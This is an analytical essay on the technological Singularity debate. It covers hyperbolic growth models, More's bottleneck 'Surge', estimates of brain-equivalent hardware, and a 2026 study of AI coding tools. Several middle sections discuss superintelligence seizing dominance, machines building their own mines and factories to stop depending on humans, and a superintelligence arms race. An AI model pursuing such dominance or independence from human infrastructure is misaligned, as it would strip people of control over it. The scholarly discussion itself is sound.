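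Kurzweil's account includes a version of Good's feedback loop, which helps explain how growth could continue when the general law alone can't. Someone has to design each new generation of computers. People with better tools can do this up to a point, but after that only minds faster than ours could sustain the growth. The acceleration therefore produces superintelligence first, and superintelligence later helps cause the acceleration. Kurzweil's Singularity falls in this later stage, so it requires superintelligence as much as Vinge's does.

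Vinge expected a break, because a new kind of mind would take over from us. Kurzweil expected people to merge with the machines, and he expected no special change in the growth curve when computers passed the brain. He also thought that computing power alone was not enough, and that engineers would have to learn the brain's methods by scanning it in detail. Machines would then "necessarily soar past" us, since they could copy skills to one another in seconds. The trend in the price of computing does not show when anyone will learn those methods, but Kurzweil argued that scanning was improving exponentially too.

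### Choosing what to measure

Alexander Chislenko, a commenter in the 1998 exchange, raised a general problem with arguments from trends. He thought people tend to watch whichever parameter is about to peak. If so, they will always see something rising almost vertically, and will soon lose interest in it.

World population fits the description well. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of population estimates and found that it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth then slowed, to about 1.4% a year when Hanson wrote and 1% by 2019. Hanson chose to model output instead, partly because wealth had begun to grow faster than population "seems able or willing to". This was a good reason, since output measures what people can do better than their number does. But Chislenko would also have expected Hanson to switch from a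 parameter whose growth had peaked to one whose growth had not.

The objection applies more strongly to Kurzweil. He showed exponential curves for computer memory, gene sequencing, wireless communication and the number of machines on the Internet. These were among the fastest-growing things of the 1990s, and charts of air speed or building height would have looked very different. Vinge avoids the problem because the feature he considers essential, superhuman intelligence, doesn't depend on any curve.

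Theodore Modis, a physicist who made forecasts from growth curves, objected that natural growth follows an S-curve, and that an exponential trend is only the early part of one. The two curves look alike until it is too late for the difference to be useful. Suppose both start at 1 and initially grow at the same rate, but the S-curve has a ceiling of 1,000. When the exponential has doubled five times, it stands at 32 and the S-curve at 31. After ten doublings they stand at 1,024 and 506, and after fifteen at 32,768 and 970. Someone with data for only the first half of that period could fit either curve and would have almost no idea where the ceiling was.

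Kurzweil accepted part of this objection. He wrote that each technology follows an S-curve, but that a new one takes over when the old one nears its limit, as had happened at least four times in computing. He argued that these S-curves together produce continuing exponential growth. But Modis's point also applies to the series, which could itself level off. Four replacements are some evidence that another will come, but they don't guarantee it.

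Kurzweil also expected the whole series to level off eventually, because he thought computing would approach the limits of matter and energy within a couple of centuries. So he and Modis disagreed about how far away the limit is. The past shape of the curve is nearly useless for settling that question, which would take an argument from physics or from the nature of intelligence.

### What later work makes of the long record

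Fitting a hyperbola to economic growth has given a wide range of dates. Hanson's own best fit reached infinity in 2004, which was one reason he rejected the method. Johansen and Sornette (2000), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, estimated 2052, give or take ten years.

Roodman's model is the most careful version. In its basic equation, the growth rate is proportional to yᴮ, where y is world output. This is Sandberg's equation with φ = 1 + B, so any B above zero sends output to infinity at a finite date. Roodman added random shocks, such as an epidemic that delays an invention by centuries, so that the model allows different histories, including ones without an explosion. He estimated B at 0.55 from data going back to 10,000 BC, which means each doubling of the economy raises its growth rate by nearly half. In the fitted model, the median date for infinite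 output is 2047, and the probability that output never becomes infinite is about 10⁻⁶⁹.

Roodman did not believe the prediction, which conflicts with physics. The probability is tiny because the model rigidly assumes that one rule has governed growth for twelve thousand years and will continue to. He concluded only that the world economy may be less stable than its recent record suggests. Output might increase greatly, most plausibly because of AI, or it might collapse if growth destroys something it depends on. He also found that theory explains accelerating growth more easily than steady growth, which economists get from their standard models only by assuming it.

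Yet growth in the richest countries has been steady for a long time. Output per person in the United States has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820. Davidson (2021), in a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, attributed this to falling birth rates. For most of history, the loop between population and ideas that Kremer modelled had made growth speed up. Around 1880, people in richer countries began to have fewer children as output rose, which broke the loop. Growth has been roughly constant since about 1900, as this explanation predicts.

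If that is right, extrapolating the old hyperbola is unjustified, because the process behind it has stopped. But Roodman had already pointed out in Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the human trajectory* that earlier slowdowns each ended in a burst of innovation. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* left open whether the long acceleration or the recent slowdown is the better guide to future growth.

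The older data may be too poor to establish even what happened. Standard estimates show growth speeding up after the year 1, compared with the previous ten thousand years. But an error of a factor of 1.5 in the estimated population for the year 1 would be enough to remove the difference, and the real error could easily be larger. In a comment on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, an online essay that questions the long acceleration, Roodman admitted that "the data are so bad" that his mathematics might offer no more insight than an informal debate. He added that modellers who just draw a curve and call the rest error could fit the Manhattan skyline. The Industrial Revolution is the only acceleration that nobody disputes, and one clear case isn't enough to tell whether growth followed a hyperbola or a sequence of modes.

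Davidson argued that AI might restart the loop if it let capital do the work of labour. More output would then pay for more machine workers, which would produce more ideas, and growth would no longer depend on the birth rate. He argued that this might make growth explosive, which he defined as world output rising by more than 30% a year. Hanson proposed something similar in 1998. Both proposals require machines that can replace people, but the machines need not surpass them. Both also face the objection Hanson raised himself. If some essential step still needs a human, a scarce material or a slow experiment, that step will limit growth, however many machine workers there are.

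## More: superintelligence without a Singularity

Max More expected superintelligence to run into bottlenecks of the same kind. In his comment for the 1998 exchange, he accepted that machines would match human thought and eventually surpass it, but he did not expect a break in history when they did. If he was right, superintelligence is not sufficient for a Singularity, even if it is necessary.

### The two assumptions

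More picked out two assumptions in Vinge's scenario:

1. Once AI reaches human level, superintelligence will follow quickly and almost automatically.
2. Once a greater-than-human intelligence exists, everything will change within hours, days or at most a few weeks, and the old rules will cease to apply.

Unlike Vinge's usual audiences, More had no doubt that someone would build a human-level AI. He also granted that weak superhumanity, a human-equivalent mind run faster, would probably follow easily, because engineers would only have to speed up the processing. But he doubted the step from there to a qualitatively better mind.

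A sped-up human mind would still have a limited imagination and a limited ability to follow long chains of reasoning. It would also have to run experiments and wait for the results. Suppose a research project takes a year, half of it spent thinking and half waiting for experiments. Someone who thinks a thousand times faster will finish it in six months and about four hours. If waiting takes up only a tenth of the year, the project can go at most ten times faster. The effect would therefore vary a great deal between fields, since mathematicians hardly ever wait for an experiment and people who test drugs wait most of the time.

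More's next reason was that cognitive scientists already have human-level intelligence and have not used it to produce a higher level. He saw no reason why AIs should do better. One AI might think much faster than one person, but people can get a similar effect by dividing a problem among a community of researchers. He thought faster thinking would make no major difference without fundamentally better ideas about intelligence. The machines might also find other pursuits just as interesting as raising their own intelligence.

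This argument is weaker than the one about experiments. Dividing up work helps only when people can do the parts at the same time. A thousand chemists can test a thousand compounds at once, but if each step of a proof depends on the one before, a thousand mathematicians can't finish it in a thousandth of the time, while a mind that runs a thousand times faster can. Scientists' failure to improve the brain may show only that brains are hard to alter, whereas a program such as a seed AI could edit itself.

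More did not think intelligence would stop at the human level. He expected large improvements to take years, decades or even centuries, which he called rapid by historical standards.

### Money, partners and factories

More found the second assumption even less plausible. He remarked that computer scientists find it easier than economists do to imagine the world transformed overnight. A superintelligence that wanted to change the world would need plenty of money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines. Anything it wanted built would take time unless advanced robotics and nanotechnology already existed. It would have to work mostly at the pace of the slower organisations around it, and as it became part of the world economy, it would speed up that economy only fractionally.

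In More's view, how much superintelligence sped up progress would depend on how many superintelligences there were and how far they outperformed everyone else. He thought one or a few would make little difference in a world of billions of augmented people and large networked companies. If superintelligence came from a closer integration of people and machines, which he thought most likely, it could spread widely and change would come faster. Even so, he expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", in which progress would accelerate but its curve would come nowhere near vertical.

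The weak point in More's argument is the small number of superintelligences. If a superintelligence is a program, its owners can copy it, and there would soon be as many as the available computers could run. Hanson's model of machine labour suggests that with enough machines, even ones that only equal human workers, the economy might double every 18 months. That is far faster than anything in history but much slower than the hours or weeks of More's second assumption, so More could reasonably have called it a Surge.

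In the same exchange, Bostrom's comment replied to the point about physical production in two ways. He expected a superintelligence to develop nanotechnology quickly, so the lack of factories might not last long. He also thought there might be a Singularity without nanotechnology, because important features of the world could change radically in a very short time, especially if those features include experiences and intelligent processing. More partly conceded this when he wrote that purely intellectual advances might be less constrained. More's argument gives a good reason to expect delays in anything people have to build, buy or approve, but much less reason to expect them in what happens inside a computer.

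Vinge devoted most of his reply to another possibility, that machines never reach human level. On speed, he only repeated that he expected a "superfast" transition but hoped for a slow one.

### Benford's resistive term

The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford objected that a simple "resistive term" can make any singularity finite, and that such a term always exists. In physics, a resistive term represents something that opposes motion, such as friction. Benford meant glitches, power failures and the anger of everyone left behind. He thought a small part of humanity might take off beyond view, but most people would barely notice, and those who left would still need to protect their physical well-being and obtain necessities.

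A small calculation shows how much this objection matters. In the hyperbolic example from the first section, a quantity grows in proportion to its own square and reaches infinity in year 20. Suppose we subtract from the growth rate a resistance proportional to the quantity's cube, so weak that growth stops only at 1,000.

| Size | Year reached without resistance | Year reached with resistance |
|---|---|---|
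| 20 | 19.00 | 19.06 |
| 100 | 19.80 | 19.89 |
| 500 | 19.96 | 20.10 |
| 990 | 19.98 | 20.21 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.99998 | never |

With resistance, the quantity never becomes infinite, but it still rises from 20 to 500 in about a year. Someone living through that year would hardly notice the difference between the two columns. Benford was right that nothing becomes infinite, but Vinge had never claimed otherwise. A resistive term prevents an abrupt change only if it is strong enough and takes effect early enough, and Benford did not estimate how strong it would be.

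Vinge answered that some apparently immovable barriers may turn out to be misconceptions. He disagreed only with Benford's conclusion that anyone who passed through the Singularity would still depend on the rest of us for physical power. He found it plausible that they would soon have their own infrastructure.

The best reply to More is that human institutions would no longer limit the pace of machines that ran their own mines, power stations and factories. But the machines would have to build all that first, starting with land and equipment that belong to humans. Vinge said only "soon", but whether the change takes weeks or decades depends largely on how long this building takes.

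### Dominant and limited AI

Michael Nielsen defined a "Dominant AI" as one that seizes control of every area in which people think their own dominance is important. He thought it was far from certain that a superintelligence would do this, although people often assume it would. As an example, he noted that the physicist Richard Feynman never ran for president. Very intelligent beings may lack the inclination or the ability to run other people's lives.

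Nielsen compared the situation to that of humans and bacteria. Both have a good claim to be the dominant species on Earth, depending on the definition, because they mostly don't compete for the same things. Superintelligent machines might likewise dominate some niche that people hardly occupy, a scenario he called "Limited AI". Parts of human life would then go on much as before, and we might use the machines as we have used the *Penicillium* fungus.

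Vinge thought Nielsen had made a good case that dominance might not occur. He suggested that we might mistake a superhuman creation for another force of nature. Superintelligences might also prefer to live elsewhere, perhaps on the surface of a neutron star, where higher data rates are possible. But he worried that second- and third-rate superhumans might still be stuck in our part of the universe. He also mentioned a slow scenario from Hans Moravec in which old-style humans keep the Earth and ruthless competition prevails everywhere else.

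The bacteria comparison offers limited comfort, because people and bacteria do compete in some places, and there people use antibiotics. The machines would also need electricity, land and metals, at least at first, and people use all of these. So Limited AI requires the machines to need little or to get their resources where people don't. Nielsen showed that this is possible, which refutes the claim that superintelligence must lead to dominance, but he didn't estimate how likely it is.

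### Sandberg's conditions for a dominant technology

Anders Sandberg considered whether a small group could use a new technology to gain practically unlimited power over everyone else. He first compared how fast people invent things with how fast that knowledge spreads. If each advance makes the next one easier, the leaders will pull further ahead when knowledge spreads slowly, but the others will keep up when it spreads quickly.

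Sandberg thought diffusion was powerful and getting faster. In the 1980s, Swedes called the mobile phone a *yuppienalle*, a yuppie's teddy bear, because almost everyone who had one was rich. By 1998 a sizeable part of the population had one, and it no longer carried status. Trade gives leaders a reason to teach others, who become better customers and partners, and scientists publish their results for anyone to read. A development project also needs specialists in many fields, so it is hard for a small group to get far ahead in all of them. He guessed that the smallest group able to keep developing technology indefinitely would be somewhere between a small nation and the whole world economy in size.

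For a technology to be dominant in Sandberg's sense, it would have to meet four conditions:

- No other technology can stop it, and neither can simple measures such as hiding and infiltration.
- The owner is far enough ahead to prevent anyone else from developing a similar or competing technology.
- The owner can detect attempts to do so.
- The owner is clearly willing to use it to dominate, even if desperate groups might strike back irrationally.

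Nuclear weapons did not meet these conditions, since the United States could not enforce worldwide control over their development. Sandberg thought superintelligence and nanotechnology would probably not meet them either, because earlier research and prototypes would precede them and rival groups would be working on them too.

His point about specialists is harder to apply to superintelligence because it depends on experts being people, who take decades to train and each know only a little. A machine that could learn any specialty and run many copies of itself might give a small group all the experts it needed. Sandberg acknowledged that he had made few assumptions about ways of raising intelligence. He thought these methods would greatly speed up growth, but they could also speed up diffusion, so it was not obvious whether the gaps between groups would widen.

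Vinge agreed that new technology would spread quickly. In the past, the most advanced places were sometimes slow to adopt it because they had invested so much in older technology. He thought such investments would matter less in an era of "throw-away" infrastructure, when new technology would be so much better and so easy to install that people would have to adopt it. He expected inequality to persist in a different form, with something like a third world scattered through every country, perhaps even block by block within cities.

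Vinge also described how belief in a dominant technology could be deadly whether or not the belief was true. Two states each run a military superintelligence programme, and both believe that whoever finishes first will win for good. Each spies on the other with better and better technology, until the race comes down to a few final hours in which both take enormous risks. He thought this might be an extinction event.

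### The Surge becomes a kind of Singularity

*Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (More and Kurzweil, 2002) revisits much of this discussion. More now distinguished three kinds of Singularity. The first is a wall beyond which we can say nothing useful about the future. The second, which he associated with Moravec, is a runaway advance of superintelligent machines that leaves people behind. The third, the Surge, is a historically brief transition to a posthuman condition, which people might go through in stages and at different times. He thought, for example, that very long lives would probably come before superintelligence.

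In 1998 More presented the Surge as an alternative to a Singularity, but by 2002 he treated it as one possible meaning of the term. His expectations had changed less. He still expected no sudden break, and he called superintelligence a central driver of the transition but not the whole of it. He put the posthuman Singularity no earlier than 2020 and probably no later than 2100, with a best guess around the middle of the century. Kurzweil's date was about 2045, and he joked that they might be only five years apart.

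A bigger disagreement between More and Kurzweil was about what happens when one part of society changes faster than another. More advised businesses and had often seen good software fail because managers had not changed procedures or incentives to fit it. He listed steel mills, electricity, the telephone and the Internet as technologies that took decades to have widespread effects. He thought Kurzweil's curves might describe how quickly people develop new technologies but not how quickly they put them to full use, because the slower parts of society hold back the faster ones.

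Kurzweil denied this. He pointed out that some people still plough with oxen, and that this has not appreciably slowed Intel's development of microprocessors. He compared resistant institutions to stones that a stream flows around. He argued that organisations that could not change would not thrive, and that adoption was itself becoming faster.

Intel doesn't need anything from a farmer with an ox, so the farmer can't delay it. But it does need electricity, customers and permission to build factories, and a delay in any of these would hold it up. Kurzweil's argument works when an innovator can bypass whoever is slow, and More's works when everybody has to go through the slow step.

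Kurzweil also reported a discussion with Moravec about whether the mathematics produces a surge or a wall. In Kurzweil's basic model, computing power is proportional to knowledge, which gives exponential growth, a surge. If the resources spent on computing also grow in proportion to knowledge, total computing power grows with the square of knowledge and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date, a wall. Kurzweil concluded that the choice between them depends on "a rather subtle difference in our assumptions". Neither formula includes the managers, regulators and customers that More was worried about.

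More admitted that he had no formal model of these brakes and that they might delay the transition by a couple of years or twenty. He allowed that Kurzweil's equations might understate the last stage, when practice catches up with technology. If institutions hold back many improvements and then adopt them all at once, the change could be more abrupt than if nothing had delayed it.

### Computers and productivity

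More's main historical evidence was the computer. Businesses had used computers for decades, he wrote in 1998, but productivity had visibly improved only in the last few years, as companies reorganised their work around them. The economist Robert Solow had noted the missing gains in 1987: "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics".

American productivity growth did speed up in the mid-1990s, though it slowed again about ten years later. Some economists agree with More that the gains from computers came late because firms first had to reorganise. Others think computers were too small a part of the economy's capital to have much effect before the 1990s, or that official statistics missed part of the benefit. The explanation matters for More's argument because a superintelligence might face a similar delay if reorganisation caused this one. If computers were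 too small a part of capital, we can learn little from the episode about how quickly institutions can change. Hanson's model is closer to this second view, since its exponent for ordinary computers was only 0.02.

The episode also can't settle how a superintelligence would fare, because a computer of the 1980s could not redesign the company that bought it.

### Writing code and releasing software

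Software offers a more direct test, because AI already does much of one step in producing it and people still do most of the others. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It covered three generations of AI tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; interactive agents, which write and edit code under the developer's supervision; and autonomous agents, which work alone on an assigned task.

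The study matched each developer who adopted a tool with one who had been similarly active exactly a year earlier. Using the earlier year reduced the risk that the comparison group included undetected AI users. The study then compared how the two developers' output changed, and based its main estimates on weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, after the initial burst of experimentation.

With all three generations of tools, the number of commits (recorded batches of changes to the code) rose by 180%. The number of projects rose by only 50%, and the number of releases, the packaged versions that users can install, by 30%. The gains shrank in much the same way for the first two generations separately:

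| Stage of production | Gain from autocomplete | Further gain from interactive agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests (proposals to merge changes) | 11% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with more human effort, such as reviewing and testing. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between the two at 0.25, so extra code is a poor replacement for checking it. Their formula and best estimates imply that, with human effort at the later stages held fixed, an infinite supply of code would raise the next stage's output by about 59% and the number of releases by only about 9%. They call the model highly stylised, and in reality developers would spend the time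 they saved on the later stages. But it shows how an enormous improvement in one step can have a small effect on the final product, as More expected.

Developers were not randomly assigned the tools, so some of the estimated gains may come from developers adopting a tool just when they are about to get busy. As a check, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to Docker, a popular programming tool without AI, and found a lasting 23% rise in commits, far below the figure for AI agents. The release figures are the least certain, because that part of the sample leaves out most developers, who had published no releases before adopting a tool. Among interactive agents, the gain in releases was 29% for users of Anthropic's Claude Code and close to zero for users of the other two products.

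The 180% is also an average of each developer's percentage change, so it doesn't mean that programmers worldwide write nearly three times as much code. The least active developers gained the most. With interactive agents, commits rose by 217% in the least active quarter and by 62% in the most active. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) used a classifier to detect AI-written code in the work of 160,000 developers. It estimated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States but had raised quarterly code contributions by only 3.6%.

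Demirer and colleagues found a further bottleneck after release. The number of new apps on Apple's App Store rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. Yet each month's new apps received no more ratings in total during their first three months than before, and the share with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86%. The extra apps may be poor, or people may have no more time and attention for them. If people lack the time and attention, better programming would not help much.

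### What would count for or against More

These results support More's mechanism, but they don't test his forecast, because the tools were not superintelligent. A superintelligence could presumably review and test code as well as write it. The bottleneck is already moving, as autonomous agents raised commits by 34% but pull requests, a later stage they can also carry out themselves, by 72%. Demirer and colleagues expect the gap between writing and releasing software to narrow as AI takes over more of the stages.

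If releases and their use began to grow as fast as the code, that would count against More, at least for software. Stronger evidence against him would be machines that build and run their own laboratories, factories and power supplies without waiting for people, since his argument depends on machines needing partners. His argument would gain support if machines clearly outthought the best human experts for a long period while drug approvals, construction and company reorganisations still took about as long as before. A gap of decades between the first human-level AI and a far superior one would support his first assumption, while a gap of weeks would refute it.

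A transition that took five or ten years would be harder to judge, because both More and Vinge could claim to have predicted it. More never gave a growth rate at which a Surge would become a Singularity, and Vinge was willing to call even a change that took a century a "Singularity".

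## Could machines pass human intelligence at all?

Max More granted that someone would build a machine as intelligent as a person, but people outside the circle found this the hardest part of the hypothesis to believe. If no one ever built one, Good's intelligence explosion could never start, and a Singularity would have to come through enhanced humans.

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined a superintelligence as a mind far ahead of the best human ones at almost everything, including wisdom and social skills. Companies and the scientific community don't qualify, because a person easily beats them at some things. Nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community, for example. This rules out Sullivan's suggestion that firms are already superhuman. The definition also leaves open whether a superintelligence is conscious.

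### Estimating the power of a brain

The optimists of the 1990s started from hardware. Moravec based his estimate on the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understand it well and robot-vision programs do a similar job. His calculation has three steps:

1. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second.
2. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. Matching the retina therefore takes a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second).
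3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes about 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

Moravec then checked this figure against computer chess. Deep Blue played at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain, and he thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess at one-thirtieth efficiency. This is a weak check because Moravec had no separate measure of Kasparov's efficiency, and a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

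Bostrom used Moravec's figure as a lower limit and estimated an upper limit by counting the brain's signals. A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with 5,000 connections each, and each connection carries about 100 signals a second, each containing perhaps 5 bits. Multiplying these gives roughly 10¹⁷ operations per second. He thought the true figure might be much lower, because large groups of neurons often fire together and carry the same message. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second. If speeds doubled every 12 to 18 months, supercomputers would reach the lower limit between 2004 and 2008 and the upper limit between 2015 and 2024.

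Opinions had differed even more at a workshop that the supercomputer company Thinking Machines held in August 1992, which *The Coming Technological Singularity* describes. The participants generally agreed that a mind could exist without a biological brain. A minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Most accepted Moravec's earlier estimate that hardware as powerful as the brain was ten to forty years away. Another minority, who suspected that single neurons do a great deal of computing, thought the computers might be ten billion times less powerful than the brain.

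Exponential growth reduces the effect of this disagreement on the predicted date. If computing power doubles every 18 months, computers would close a thousandfold gap in 15 years and a ten-billionfold gap in 50. The two minorities' estimates for the brain differed by a factor of ten million, which changes the date by only 35 years. That assumes the growth continues for half a century, and Bostrom thought Moore's law had little predictive power beyond about fifteen years.

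The hardware forecasts were fairly accurate. Bostrom reported in an October 2005 postscript that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, more than Moravec's figure. Supercomputers had passed the upper limit by 2018.

Moravec also predicted that machines costing about $1,000 would have the necessary power in the 2020s. He thought they would have to be that cheap because nobody would use a twenty-million-dollar computer to do what any person can do. Grace (2015) converts his estimate to about 3 × 10¹³ floating-point operations per second, the usual measure for modern hardware. Nvidia's RTX 3080 graphics card, which went on sale for $699 in 2020, has a peak speed of about that much. But Moravec thought a brain also needed 100,000 gigabytes of memory, and the card has ten. Bostrom had expected speed, not memory, to be the bottleneck.

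### Fast insects

None of this makes a computer intelligent. Chislenko put the objection best in his 1998 comment, where he wrote that if we can now model the intelligence of a small insect, a million times more memory and speed will give us only "a lot of very fast insects". Better minds would need better designs, and either humans, who are slow, or an automatic process such as simulated evolution would have to produce them.

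Vinge had partly anticipated this in 1993. He thought self-aware machines could not realistically arrive before hardware matched the brain, and that they could arrive much later. He expected the software to involve many false starts, so hardware would be substantially more powerful than the brain by the time the machines arrived.

Bostrom thought programmers could avoid designing a mind in detail by copying the way brains learn. Much of the cortex seems to be a general learning mechanism that experience adapts to particular tasks. When researchers redirected visual signals into the auditory cortex of newborn ferrets, that area became sensitive to visual features. People who have been blind from an early age can use their visual cortex to read Braille. If the cortex works this way, engineers mainly need the right learning rules, a suitable starting structure and plenty of sensory input. Bostrom's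 "wild guess" was that neuroscientists would know enough by about 2012.

He expected the sensory input to be easy to supply and the starting structure to be harder. The approach could prove unexpectedly difficult if each mental ability depended on its own complicated inborn wiring, though the evidence from ferrets and Braille readers suggested otherwise. He noted that backpropagation, the standard way of training artificial neural networks, worked well for up to a few thousand neurons but scaled poorly beyond that. Developers have since used it to train networks with many billions of adjustable connections, without waiting for neuroscientists to work out how the cortex learns.

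### Murphy's Counterpoint

In his reply to More, Vinge imagined that it was 2050, machines had never reached human-level intelligence, and someone had to explain why this had been obvious all along. He thought the most likely explanation was "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", the idea that the maximum effectiveness of a software system grows in proportion to the logarithm of the hardware's effectiveness.

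Suppose hardware starts at 1,000 units and improves a thousandfold every 15 years, and software effectiveness is the base-10 logarithm of the number of units.

| Year | Hardware | Software effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10³ | 3 |
| 15 | 10⁶ | 6 |
| 45 | 10¹² | 12 |
| 105 | 10²⁴ | 24 |

The first doubling of effectiveness takes 15 years, the second 30 and the third 60. This is the reverse of hyperbolic growth.

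Vinge did not claim that the principle was true. He called his statement of it a "bungle" because he had no way to measure the effectiveness of software. The starting value of 1,000 in the table is also arbitrary. Even taken literally, the principle implies only that software would take longer to pass human level, because a logarithm keeps rising as long as the hardware improves. Software would fall short permanently only if the hardware also stopped improving, as Vinge had suggested in 1993 that it might.

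### Lanier on brittle software

In *One Half a Manifesto*, the virtual reality pioneer Jaron Lanier (2000) gave some practical reasons to expect software to lag behind hardware. He objected to what he called "cybernetic totalism", a set of beliefs that included an approaching takeover by machines. The Extropians did not dispute his starting point. In a message to their list, Molloy (2000) asked who would deny that software had failed to keep up with hardware, and added, "No news there".

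Lanier's example was a program that indexed the files on his laptop. It had taken about an hour ten years earlier, but had to run overnight on a new laptop that was far better in every respect. One reason was that the work in many tasks grows faster than the data. A program that compares every file with every other does a hundred times the work when there are ten times as many files. Another reason was that the parts of a computer improve at different rates, and disk capacity had grown faster than the speed of the connections to disks.

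Lanier put most of the blame on brittleness. Software "breaks before it bends", so one small mismatch can stop a whole system, and every new piece has to fit the old ones exactly. As a program grows, more of it consists of old code that programmers have to work around. Lanier saw no evidence that Moore's law could overcome these problems without some unforeseen intellectual achievement. If hardware kept improving and software stayed mediocre, he expected "a planet of helpdesks", with almost everyone alive maintaining computers.

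Lanier asked whether software is unwieldy because people make mistakes or because of something in software itself. A machine programmer might do better if people are to blame, but it would have the same trouble if the cause is intrinsic to software. He found some support for the second answer in biology, where the things that change quickly don't change very much. Germs soon become resistant to antibiotics but would take a very long time to evolve into owls. He thought the same would apply to a neural network that people hoped would grow until it could rewrite its own operating system.

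This argument can't rule out human-level intelligence. Evolution produced the human brain despite being slow and having no programmer, so nothing intrinsic to complex systems makes that level impossible. The brain doesn't prove that anything more intelligent is possible. But Bostrom pointed out that a human-level program would think faster on faster hardware, and that one program could copy a skill from another without having to learn it. People can do neither, so a machine that equalled a person would already have a way to surpass them.

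In the test that Alan Turing proposed, a machine succeeds if a human judge can't tell it from a person. Lanier also pointed out that this can happen because the machine has become cleverer or because the person has become less so. He wrote that Americans were already taking out unnecessary loans to raise the credit ratings that simple programs gave them. His point is a reason to distrust any test that relies on a judge's impression, but it matters less for a chess game or for a proof that mathematicians can check.

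### Searle and Penrose

Two well-known arguments were meant to show that no computer program could ever have a mind like ours. *The Coming Technological Singularity* treats them alike and accepts that there may never be a Singularity if either is valid, but the two arguments have quite different consequences.

The philosopher John Searle asked readers to imagine a person who knows no Chinese, locked in a room with a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside send in questions in Chinese, and the person follows the rules to produce answers as good as a native speaker's. The person still understands no Chinese, and Searle concluded that a computer running a program doesn't understand anything either.

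Searle assumes in his Chinese room argument that the program's answers are good. If the argument is sound, it shows that running a program is not enough for understanding or consciousness, but it does not limit what the program can do. A machine that understood nothing, in Searle's sense, could still design a better machine. It would not be "awake", as Vinge's first route requires, but it would meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and could set off Good's intelligence explosion.

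One can also take consciousness seriously and still expect superhuman machines. In *One Half an Argument*, his reply to Lanier on Edge, Kurzweil agreed that subjective experience is real and important, but he kept his forecasts.

The physicist Roger Penrose argued that no computer program could match everything a human mathematician does. Kurt Gödel had proved that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable. Penrose held that a human mathematician can see that the statement is true, and so can't be following those rules, as a computer program would. He looked to physics to explain this ability, and he and the anesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff later proposed that it depends on quantum effects in microtubules, tiny structures inside cells.

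If Penrose is right, an ordinary computer can never be ultraintelligent in Good's sense, because people would beat it in at least one intellectual activity. It might still far surpass us in engineering or medicine. Engineers might also build a machine that uses the same physics as the brain, and Vinge's biological route would remain open.

The usual reply to Penrose is that a mathematician can know Gödel's statement is true only by knowing that the rules are consistent. Nobody could check the consistency of rules complicated enough to describe a human mind, and mathematicians make mistakes, so their own reasoning may not be consistent. I think this reply is sufficient. Bostrom considered the quantum proposal implausible and set it aside without argument.

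### Bill Joy accepts the premise

Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, was with Searle in a hotel bar in 1998 when Kurzweil joined them. Kurzweil said people were going to become robots or fuse with them, and Searle objected that robots couldn't be conscious. Joy had always thought sentient robots were science fiction, but he came away alarmed that they might soon exist.

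Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, accepted most of the technical forecast. Until 1999 he had thought Moore's law might last only until about 2010, but progress in building circuits from single molecules persuaded him that it could continue for another thirty years. That would make computers a million times as powerful by 2030, which he thought enough for an intelligent robot. Once such a robot existed, it was "only a small step" to robots that made improved copies of themselves. He feared self-replication most because, unlike a bomb, which explodes only once, robots, engineered organisms and nanotechnology could multiply out of control.

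Joy had much the same experience of software as Lanier. He had spent his career struggling to make computers reliable, and he wrote that he had never felt he was designing an intelligent machine. Lanier concluded that the machines were unlikely to take over, while Joy thought that people overestimate their ability to design things and that intelligent machines would probably turn out worse than their makers hoped.

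Joy's essay adds little to the case for the premise. He went from computing power to intelligent robots in a sentence or two, without explaining who would write the software. Chislenko and Lanier questioned this step. Joy did show that someone could believe the forecast without welcoming it.

### The turn to biological methods

Vinge proposed a way to tell whether Murphy's Counterpoint held true. If people went on building large systems by "software engineering", with deterministic methods, he would bet on the Counterpoint. If the most powerful systems began to rely on non-deterministic, biological approaches, the Singularity was probably on its way. In that case, he thought, the best way to describe such systems in ten or fifteen years might be to compare them to animals. He expected people to accept some animal-like unpredictability from them even where lives were at stake, as they had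 long done with dogs.

The change had already begun when he wrote this. Moravec described how programs that read printed text had once relied on hand-built detectors for the parts of letters, while the latest ones learned everything from examples. Sphinx II, a speech recogniser from Carnegie Mellon University, learned from hundreds of hours of speech recorded by thousands of volunteers.

Today's neural networks match Vinge's description fairly well. Open Philanthropy describes training as turning computation and data into software that people would not know how to write directly. Developers choose the network's structure and the training method, but nobody writes the rules the trained network follows. Many systems also select outputs partly at random, so the same question can get different answers.

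Trained networks also avoid some of the brittleness that Lanier described. He complained that software has to be perfect "in a universe that prefers statistics", but a trained network learns statistical patterns. A misspelt word that would stop an ordinary program usually makes little difference to a language model. However, the model can produce a fluent answer that is wrong, which can be harder to notice than a crash.

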